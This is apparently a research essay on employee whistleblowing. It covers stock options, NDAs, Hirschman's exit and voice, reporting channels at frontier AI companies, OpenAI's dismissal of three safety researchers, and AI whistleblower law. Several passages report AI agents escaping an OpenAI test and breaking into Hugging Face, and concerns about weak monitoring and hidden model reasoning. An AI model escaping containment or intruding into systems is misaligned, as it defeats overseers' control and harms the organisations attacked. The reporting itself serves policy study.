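Pay can also give employees a reason to stay silent. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose an engineer has options that she can use now to buy 10,000 of her employer's shares at $20 each, and the shares trade at $50. Her options are worth $300,000. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A fall of that size would cut the share price to $40 and the value of her options by a third, to $200,000.

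Companies usually make employees wait before they can use their options or sell their shares, and those who leave earlier lose whatever has not "vested". If half of the engineer's options are unvested, dismissal would cost her another $100,000. The fall in the share price would hurt her whoever exposed the fraud, but she risks losing the unvested half only if she reports it herself. She could also keep quiet until her options vest, sell the shares and then report the fraud.

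Stock pay could also have the opposite effect. According to *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, executives paid in stock should be more willing to report a fraud, because shareholders benefit in the long run when someone stops it before it gets out of control. This argument works best for people who expect to hold their shares for years, since someone who plans to sell sooner gains if the fraud stays hidden until after the sale.

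*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether stock options keep ordinary employees quiet. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the study used 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies accused of misreporting their finances. From the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, these companies granted rank-and-file employees options averaging 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. They also granted more options during this period than in other years. Fortune (2017) puts the increase at 14%.

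Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. This is the most direct evidence that options discourage reports, but the researchers could not assign options at random, so companies that grant many options may also differ in how well they hide fraud or how many employees know about it. In a published response, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

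Options might also encourage the misconduct itself. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when employees received more of their pay in options, their companies did more to make earnings look better. The companies did this mostly by changing business decisions (a company might delay spending until the next quarter, for example) and less through accounting adjustments. The relation was weaker where monitoring was stronger. If employees with options help inflate earnings, they have a reason to stay silent even when managers aren't trying to buy their silence, because a report would expose their own part in it.

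Dyck and colleagues found little evidence that stock options make employees more likely to expose fraud. When they counted employees with large option holdings among the people who had a financial stake in exposing fraud, that group was still no more likely than others to expose it. Together, the studies make it plausible that equity discourages some reports, at least about matters that would lower the share price, but none gives a reliable estimate of how many.

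### Secrecy agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from sharing certain information. Companies use NDAs to protect trade secrets, but some are broad enough to cover misconduct. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes a contract from the film producer Harvey Weinstein's company that covered all non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of its executives. A non-disparagement agreement forbids statements that harm the company's reputation, even if they reveal no secret.

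Nondisclosure agreements are common. Sockin and colleagues cite data on 33,000 American workers, 57% of whom had signed one. The share ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Three states restricted these agreements after the #MeToo movement revealed how they had been used to conceal sexual harassment.

| State | In force from | What employers could no longer use NDAs to conceal | Existing agreements |
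|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Covered |
| New Jersey | March 2019 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment | Not covered |
| Illinois | January 2020 | Unlawful employment practices, if the employer had imposed the NDA as a condition of the job | Not covered |

Sockin and colleagues used the new laws as a natural experiment, studying reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers anonymously. They reasoned that a law about NDAs should matter most in industries where many workers have signed one. They therefore measured how the gap in reviews between industries with many and few NDAs changed in the three states, and subtracted the change in the same gap elsewhere. They did this to separate the effects of the NDA laws from those of other laws against harassment that the states passed around the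 same time.

In an industry with average use of NDAs, the laws lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars on a five-star scale, or 5%. The share of reviews that mentioned harassment rose from 1.9% to about 2.3%. People who gave poor ratings were also 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they feared retaliation less. The version published in 2026 has similar results. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports a 6% fall in ratings and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

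Workplaces probably did not suddenly get worse, since employers who can no longer hide misconduct have more reason to prevent it. However, the three laws also protected employees from retaliation, which may explain some of the effect. News coverage probably contributed too, because the effect on ratings shrank by a fifth when the researchers accounted for how much the press had written about NDAs in each state. Some people may have spoken up because they learned from the news that their contracts could no longer silence them.

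Most Glassdoor reviews are not whistleblowing. A review that warns job seekers about long hours discloses no wrongdoing, and its readers cannot fix the problem. Complaints to authorities are closer to whistleblowing, but the evidence on them is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% after the laws. But charges by women were already rising the year before, and the estimated increase for women alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Safety inspections prompted by complaints rose by an estimated 43%, but this increase was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the pandemic had begun in the meantime. The study therefore gives good evidence that NDAs suppress public criticism of employers, but only weak evidence that they suppress reports to regulators.

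NDAs may also keep information from journalists. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies received more press coverage after states weakened NDAs about misconduct. The additional articles were mostly about topics like legal issues and corporate responsibility, and coverage became more negative. Employees talking to reporters would explain this well, but reporters may also have been more interested in misconduct in those states.

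Limits on secrecy could hurt people who want to settle a complaint privately, because an employer might pay less if it can't buy silence. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) describes research on California's STAND Act, which restricts secrecy in settlements of harassment and assault cases. The researchers found none of the dramatic harms critics had predicted. They also found that forced silence had left some survivors isolated, afraid of legal action and struggling to find work. People who can't explain why they left a job may find it harder to get another.

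### Leaving quietly or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the ease of leaving an organization affects whether people speak up. Near and Miceli took the distinction between exit and voice from him. Hirschman's account supports two opposite predictions about whistleblowing. An engineer with a good job offer elsewhere should be more likely to report wrongdoing, because she has less to fear from dismissal and her employer may listen more carefully to avoid losing her. But she can also take the offer and avoid the conflict. If the people who care most about the wrongdoing leave first, the organization loses those most likely to have reported it. Hirschman thought loyalty could delay this, because loyal members stay longer and try to improve things.

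Both predictions can be true of the same workplace. Suppose 100 people see wrongdoing when jobs are scarce, and 10 report it, 5 leave quietly and 85 stay and say nothing. When jobs are plentiful, 15 might report it and 40 might leave quietly. A survey of the remaining staff would miss the 40 who left and make the organization look more open than it is.

The most direct test comes from *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026). Dahl and Knepper used rises in unemployment and a sharp cut in unemployment benefits to examine what happens to harassment charges when workers would find it harder to manage without their current job. Nobody can count unreported incidents, so the researchers looked at whether the charges victims did file became more serious.

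Suppose that victims normally report 20 severe cases and 20 milder ones. If jobs become scarce and victims report only 15 severe cases and 5 milder ones, the severe share rises from 50% to 75% because victims have stopped reporting most of the milder cases. Dahl and Knepper found that charges became more selective in this way after both changes, which implies that more victims stayed silent. The method would mislead if hard times also made the harassment worse, but data on anonymous Google searches about workplace harassment gave further support for their conclusion.

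These results favor the prediction that people speak up more when they have good alternatives. If good alternatives mainly led people to leave quietly, victims should have reported more of the milder cases when jobs were scarce, but they reported fewer. The finding that safety complaints rise with unemployment benefits also supports this prediction, but it is a weaker test of Hirschman's account because those benefits mostly go to people who lose their jobs, not to those who quit.

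Both findings concern people who may be victims themselves. Someone who discovers that her company is deceiving its customers can escape the problem by changing jobs, and may then have less reason to pursue it. Dyck and colleagues discuss Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom the press called the company's whistleblower, and conclude that a subordinate best protects her reputation by changing jobs as soon as possible without reporting anything. They base this judgment on a small number of cases, but counts of complaints don't include people who leave without reporting.

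A former employee can no longer be fired for reporting, but she may still need a reference, hold shares in the company or have signed an NDA. In Sockin and colleagues' study, the new laws seemed to affect current employees slightly more than former ones, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

A whistleblower's prospects also depend on whether she can find another job. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 people who had filed fraud lawsuits against public companies. On average, they started their next job about 1.1 years after the old one ended. The new job was as good or better for 52% and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the remaining profiles had too little information. About 35% changed industry. These outcomes are much better than the blacklisting that Kenny and colleagues' respondents described, but people whose careers have collapsed are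 less likely to keep a public profile.

None of these studies counted the people who saw wrongdoing and left without reporting it, so they can't show how common this was. Changes to the law on non-compete agreements, which forbid departing workers to join or start a competitor, could help researchers measure it. If a state banned these agreements, leaving would become easier, and researchers could ask both leavers and stayers what they had seen and whom they had told. Comparing workers who have signed a non-compete with those who haven't would be less informative, because at least 95% of companies that use non-competes also use NDAs, according to data that Sockin and colleagues cite. Researchers might therefore attribute silence to the non-compete when the NDA had caused it.

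## How do AI companies differ as places to report from?

Frontier AI companies don't publish figures on how many employees report concerns or what happens to those who do. Outsiders rely on interviews, written policies and a series of public disputes, most of them at OpenAI. These sources show some differences between the companies' rules, but they can't show how many employees see something wrong and keep quiet.

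### What insiders say about the channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share did not know about or did not understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. AIWI also says employees suspect that a report would achieve nothing, or that the official channel is a trap that would make their working lives harder.

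One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. At such a company, an employee who took the training only to learn her options would signal to her manager that she was thinking about a report.

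The expectation of subtle punishment fits the federal surveys, in which shunning and poor appraisals were far more common than dismissal. But AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and it does not separate their answers by company. People with a grievance have more reason to talk to a whistleblower organization, and AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish their policies. Its interviews are good evidence that some insiders distrust the channels, but they do not reliably show how many.

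A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could provide better figures. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them and which reporting channels they know about. In June 2026 AIWI was still recruiting participants. It had promised a report but had not published any results, sample size or response rate.

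Even a large sample would leave some of these questions open. Respondents choose to take part, so the survey could overrepresent people with strong feelings about the subject. They don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank the companies. It screens out impostors with trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious employees who notice the contradiction might not take part.

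### What the written rules promise

In June 2026 AIWI rated how open OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral were about their whistleblowing systems. All six disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy. None published outcomes, such as how many reports it had received or how many of the people who made them had since left.

These ratings measure openness, not quality, so an unpublished policy could be better than OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the unpublished policies very hard to assess, according to AIWI. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, a separate review of what seven companies had disclosed, found wide differences in what the channels cover, how they protect people from retaliation and how independently reports are reviewed. An evaluation of more than 70 companies in the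 Netherlands placed Google's system among the bottom three, though that result is not specific to Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, is a detailed example of such a system. It handles misconduct concerns and AI safety concerns differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
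| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or an anonymous line | Normal discussion, with Compliance and the anonymous line available at any time |
| What the company examines | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
| Timing | Acknowledgment within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in most cases | No deadline |

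Suppose an employee thinks OpenAI is about to release a model after too little testing. If a manager deliberately skipped a test that company policy requires, the employee can report misconduct and expect an investigation. If executives discussed the risk and accepted it, Compliance may conclude that the right people made the decision and close the matter. The employee may not know which happened, because she may not have been involved in the decision.

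The softer process for safety concerns has a reasonable purpose, because researchers often disagree about risk and a compliance officer is poorly placed to decide which of two experts is right. But the employee in this example wants to change the decision, and under the policy the company promises only to check how it made that decision. If perceived efficacy matters as much as the federal surveys suggest, employees will have less reason to use this channel for the hazards that worry them most.

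OpenAI tells employees that they may report to outside authorities, such as regulators and Congress, without informing the company first, and it promises not to retaliate if they do. The promise does not mention journalists or independent safety organizations, except in an appendix on European law, and the policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An engineer would therefore have the company's written protection if she took a concern to a congressional office, but not if she took it to a nonprofit with more technical knowledge.

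### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

According to AIWI, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after press reports about the agreements it asked departing employees to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case.

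In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. Those laws, they said, protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

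The letter asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. OpenAI's 2026 policy provides part of this, with an anonymous line and a statement that employees may go to regulators. However, the company's Compliance team manages the line and decides whether a safety concern should go to the board's safety committee, and no independent organization receives reports.

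Several other people left OpenAI around the same time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among people known for their concerns about AI safety. One was Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control very capable AI. He said publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

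In Hirschman's terms, Leike and Kokotajlo combined exit with voice. Some of the others who left may have had unrelated reasons, or may have had the same concerns and said nothing. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and studies of people who leave any workplace have the same problem.

### How openly do employees disagree?

Some AI employees criticize their employers in public, which is some evidence that fear doesn't keep most of them silent. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes posts that two employees wrote while working at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mikita Balesni named his employer and put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%.

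Employees have also spoken out in large groups. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just removed. They organized quickly against the people formally in charge, but they were defending their boss, which is much easier than accusing him. A later investigation cleared the way for Altman to rejoin the board. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

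In the summer of 2026, staff at several major AI developers signed a letter calling for slower development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher, said 1,386 people had signed and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. Many of the other 90% or so may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it, so we can't assume they were afraid to sign.

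Signing a letter with more than a thousand others is also much safer than reporting one's own manager. The signatories asked for an industry-wide policy change and did not have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. By the definition most researchers use, signing such a letter is employee voice but not whistleblowing. It shows that many AI employees will say the technology is dangerous, but not whether they would report a colleague who hid a failed safety test.

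A resignation in September 2026 falls somewhere between the two. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, left and published a warning about the technology. One of his reasons for leaving, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), was that AI developers themselves sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He disclosed his colleagues' beliefs rather than a specific act by Anthropic. Whether that counts as whistleblowing depends on whether he thought it illegitimate for a company to build something its own staff considered so dangerous.

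Coxon's warning got results that few ordinary reports get. Alarm grew in Washington, and senators were soon discussing new rules. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and other industry leaders had agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed those calls. Other employees could reasonably conclude that a public resignation gets attention, but Coxon resigned just after a widely reported AI accident at OpenAI, and someone who did the same in a quieter month might get no response.

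The closest thing to a known internal report came months before that accident, in which hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, which cites The New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could be released on time.

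If this account is right, the two employees felt safe enough to speak but failed to change anything, which researchers who study employee voice would call psychological safety without impact. The case may not be representative, because the attack gave journalists a reason to look for earlier warnings. They had no such reason to look for warnings that executives acted on, or for warnings about accidents that never occurred.

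### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

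The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the events. On September 1, a news site claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its security investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of the leak. Greenblatt denies it.

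The investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI fired the three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

Each of them remembers a somewhat different explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to examine the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

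According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI reasoning visible to humans, but says he had permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

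OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also says it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

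Both accounts could be partly true. A company that has just lost a valuable secret has good reason to look for the leaker, and disappearing messages make it hard for an employee to show that she did nothing wrong. Managers may also punish a persistent critic for a breach of the rules that they would forgive in a popular engineer. The best evidence would be what happened to the other people the investigators questioned. The researchers' account would be more plausible if some of those people had also used Signal for work but were less outspoken and kept their jobs.

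OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Aschenbrenner also disputes the reason for his dismissal in 2024. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

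Repeated disputes of this kind make the innocent explanations less convincing, but they don't show that OpenAI retaliates more than its competitors. The press covers OpenAI closely, many of its staff post in public, and a company that settles its disputes quietly would look better from outside. A high count of public disputes, like a high count of hotline reports, may partly reflect how willing people are to speak.

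It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers by the definition used in most research. They had argued inside OpenAI against designs that would make AI systems harder to understand, and Korbak had also complained that METR would not get enough access. They were reporting wrongdoing if they thought OpenAI was breaking a commitment to the public, but not if they only thought it was making bad decisions that it had a right to make. The House Democrats call them "apparent whistleblowers", but nobody has published the exact words the three used inside the company.

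### What colleagues may have learned

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. Someone deciding whether to call an outside auditor doesn't know what the three did wrong and can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest choice is not to call. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

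These are secondhand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured the effect. The prediction fits research in other workplaces, where employees judge the risk of speaking by how managers treat their colleagues. A drop after October in the number of concerns reaching OpenAI's anonymous line or its outside auditors would strengthen it, but neither figure is public.

OpenAI's written policy may add to the uncertainty. It lists the company's security investigators as one place to report misconduct. According to The Wall Street Journal, the same team questioned the three researchers and examined their phones. The policy also counts using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so many of his colleagues may have broken this rule without thinking of it as a rule.

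The three researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

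Anthropic went further in October by giving METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories. An Anthropic researcher who talks to METR can therefore point to written instructions, which should make the conversation much less risky. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's safety systems in a pilot, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

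But one of Anthropic's exceptions is the design of its models, because the company says there is a high risk that this information would leak. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were worried about exactly these designs. A researcher at Anthropic with the same concern could tell METR that a model had behaved badly, but not that its design had made the behavior harder to detect. The two companies may therefore differ less on this subject than they appear to.

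In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

### Shares and a small number of employers

Kokotajlo's case shows how much an AI employee can have at stake. His shares were worth about 14 times the $140,000 that Dey and colleagues estimate a fraud whistleblower can expect to receive. The shares had vested, so he would normally have kept them whatever he said, but OpenAI's exit agreement put them at risk.

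His case also shows that a large sum does not silence everyone. One case cannot show how many people signed the agreement because they could not afford to refuse, and those who signed had promised not to criticize the company. An employee who joined earlier might have held far more than $2 million, and a new one with few vested shares would have had less to lose.

The small number of employers could make losing a job more harmful. Reuters names only Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies known for the most advanced models, and AIWI's survey covers just six companies. If a researcher loses her job at one of them and the others consider her a risk, she may have to leave this kind of work. If her right to stay in the country also depends on her employer, dismissal could force her to move abroad, and a promise of compensation two years later would be little help.

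Researchers at rival companies also know one another. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, and their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Contacts at other companies can help a researcher find a new job quickly, but they can also hear that she is difficult to work with. METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI's investigators had reportedly named him as a suspected leaker, so a dispute with one company does not rule out every other job. However, METR is a nonprofit and probably can't match what a frontier company pays in shares.

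These examples show what could influence a decision to report, and the studies of options, secrecy agreements and unemployment benefits make the influence plausible. Neither the examples nor the studies show how large it is among AI staff. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much of employees' pay is in shares, how often people move between the companies and how many depend on a visa, and to compare those who reported with those who kept quiet.

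### When a danger breaks no rule

Unlike an auditor, an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often has no written standard to point to. Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face attack as an example. If an employee had realized beforehand that the agents might escape and had warned a government agency, she would have been reporting a danger, and it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her.

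This may affect her decision to report as well as her legal position. Federal employees who doubted that they had enough proof, or that what they had seen was really wrong, were less likely to report it. An AI researcher may have excellent evidence of what a model did in a test and still not know whether releasing the model would be wrong, because no law or professional standard sets how much risk is acceptable. Two equally careful researchers could therefore disagree about the same result.

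A company's own commitments can partly fill the gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, and the company's policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern. An employee who sees that the company has not followed the framework can report a specific violation. But a company can rewrite its framework, and a concern about a danger the framework does not mention is again a matter of opinion.

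Existing law might also cover more than employees think. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he claims the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If the court agrees with the attorney general, a future employee who warns about poor containment could argue that she is reporting a breach of law. No court has yet tested the claims, so this argument is not yet safe to rely on.

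### Where legal protection stands

The main laws and proposals differ in what a report has to be about.

| Law | What a protected report concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a company's failure to comply with the law | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | A potential breach of EU law, including the AI Act | In force |
| US federal laws for private employees | Specific kinds of wrongdoing, which usually do not include AI safety | In force |
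| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A substantial and specific danger to the public, a breach of federal AI law, or a security weakness | Before Congress |

Sayidali and colleagues write that California protects a safety warning only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee would struggle to show in advance that a flaw could kill 51 people and not 30. Winshell (2025) adds in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

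The European rules cover more people. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, they protect former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff. They also protect some disclosures to the press, for example if an employee has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public interest. However, a report must still concern a potential breach of law, so a European employee who fears a danger that no law addresses has much the same problem as an American one.

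The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address this problem. It would protect someone who reasonably believes that an AI system poses a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades, so courts have experience applying it. The bill would also cover a company's failure to respond properly to such a danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would reduce what a reporter might lose, but it offers no reward.

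In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

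Other proposals would help by giving employees a rule whose violation they could report. Senators have discussed a "duty of care" that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, though Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. In the House, the Frontier Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, was rewriting it to require more reporting of safety incidents. If such a rule became law, an employee who saw her company hide an incident would only have to show that the company had failed to report it, without having to argue about how dangerous it was.
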